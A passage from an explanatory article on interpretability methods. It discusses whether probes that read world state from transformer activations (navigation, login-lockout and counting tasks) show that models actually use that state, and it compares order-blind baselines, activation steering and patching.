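| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The high probe scores may partly reflect counting moves. On a perfect grid, the starting point and the number of moves in each direction determine the location, regardless of order. Manhattan's streets are close enough to a perfect grid that an order-blind baseline could do well. Vafa and colleagues do not report such a baseline, and their probe's 10% score on an untrained transformer is not a substitute for one.

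The failures had practical consequences for the model trained on shortest paths. It completed 99% of journeys with legal moves, but only 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, and 6% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random walks failed the compression test half the time but still completed every journey with 10% of its moves replaced, so a model can handle detours well without treating equivalent histories alike.

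For the lock, two kinds of pair are useful in the compression test. Pairs with the same bag, such as FFRR and RFFR, show whether irrelevant differences in order affect the model, but an order-blind model passes them automatically. Pairs with different bags, such as FFF and FFR, show whether the model treats "locked" as one state regardless of how the account became locked.

### State that is readable but not used

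*Baked-in State Probing*, by Toshniwal, Livescu and colleagues (2022), drew attention to a gap between what probes find and how models behave. Earlier probes had done fairly well at reading the state of the world from models that processed simple instructions. A test based on the models' own predictions gave different results, and the researchers concluded that the models were "either not capturing the world state or not using it". An order-blind baseline can help separate these explanations. If the probe does not beat the ceiling, there may be no tracked state to use. If it beats the stronger baselines as well, it becomes more plausible that the model tracks the state but does not use it.

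Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied errors where a probe is right and the model is wrong. Each text paired six names with six tasks, and the model then had to give one person's task. The fully trained Pythia-1.4B was wrong in 272 of 400 trials, but a probe gave the right task in 225 of those. The pairs never changed, so this tested memory rather than state tracking.

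The researchers then pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This raised the model's accuracy from 32% to 75% on a separate set of 400 trials. The model can therefore respond to the direction the probe found. This does not prove that the unedited model uses that direction, because an edit can create an effect that does not normally occur.

An error also doesn't show that the model lost the information before its output. Suppose a model always gives the first answer a score of 0, and gives the second a score of −1 when that answer is correct and −2 when it is wrong. The model always chooses the first answer, but you can tell from the second score which answer is correct. Ravulapalli and Chadha use this example to show that a probe can find the correct answer every time the model errs, even if the model's final scores contain all the information.

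*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers a more direct way to find out which part of a probe's information the model uses. It divides the probe's features into those the model also uses and those only the probe uses. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

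*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the activations that represented the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from those parts. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

Patching does not need a probe, so it could test whether the count is really missing in the login experiment, where the probe could not separate "two failures" from "locked". Two of the reordered sessions shown earlier make a suitable pair, since one ends in "locked" and the other in "two failures". A researcher could ask Qwen after each session whether another login attempt is allowed, then swap activations between the two sessions and see whether the answers switch too. If Qwen cannot answer the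 question correctly before the swap, the swap cannot show that it uses the count.

*whack a mole with a broken hammer* planned a different behavioural test but did not run it. The test would have given the model a task that required writing and checked whether it broke the rules. The paper also names causal tests as a natural next step. Without such a test, the 80.8% probe score shows only that some of the state can be read from Qwen's activations.
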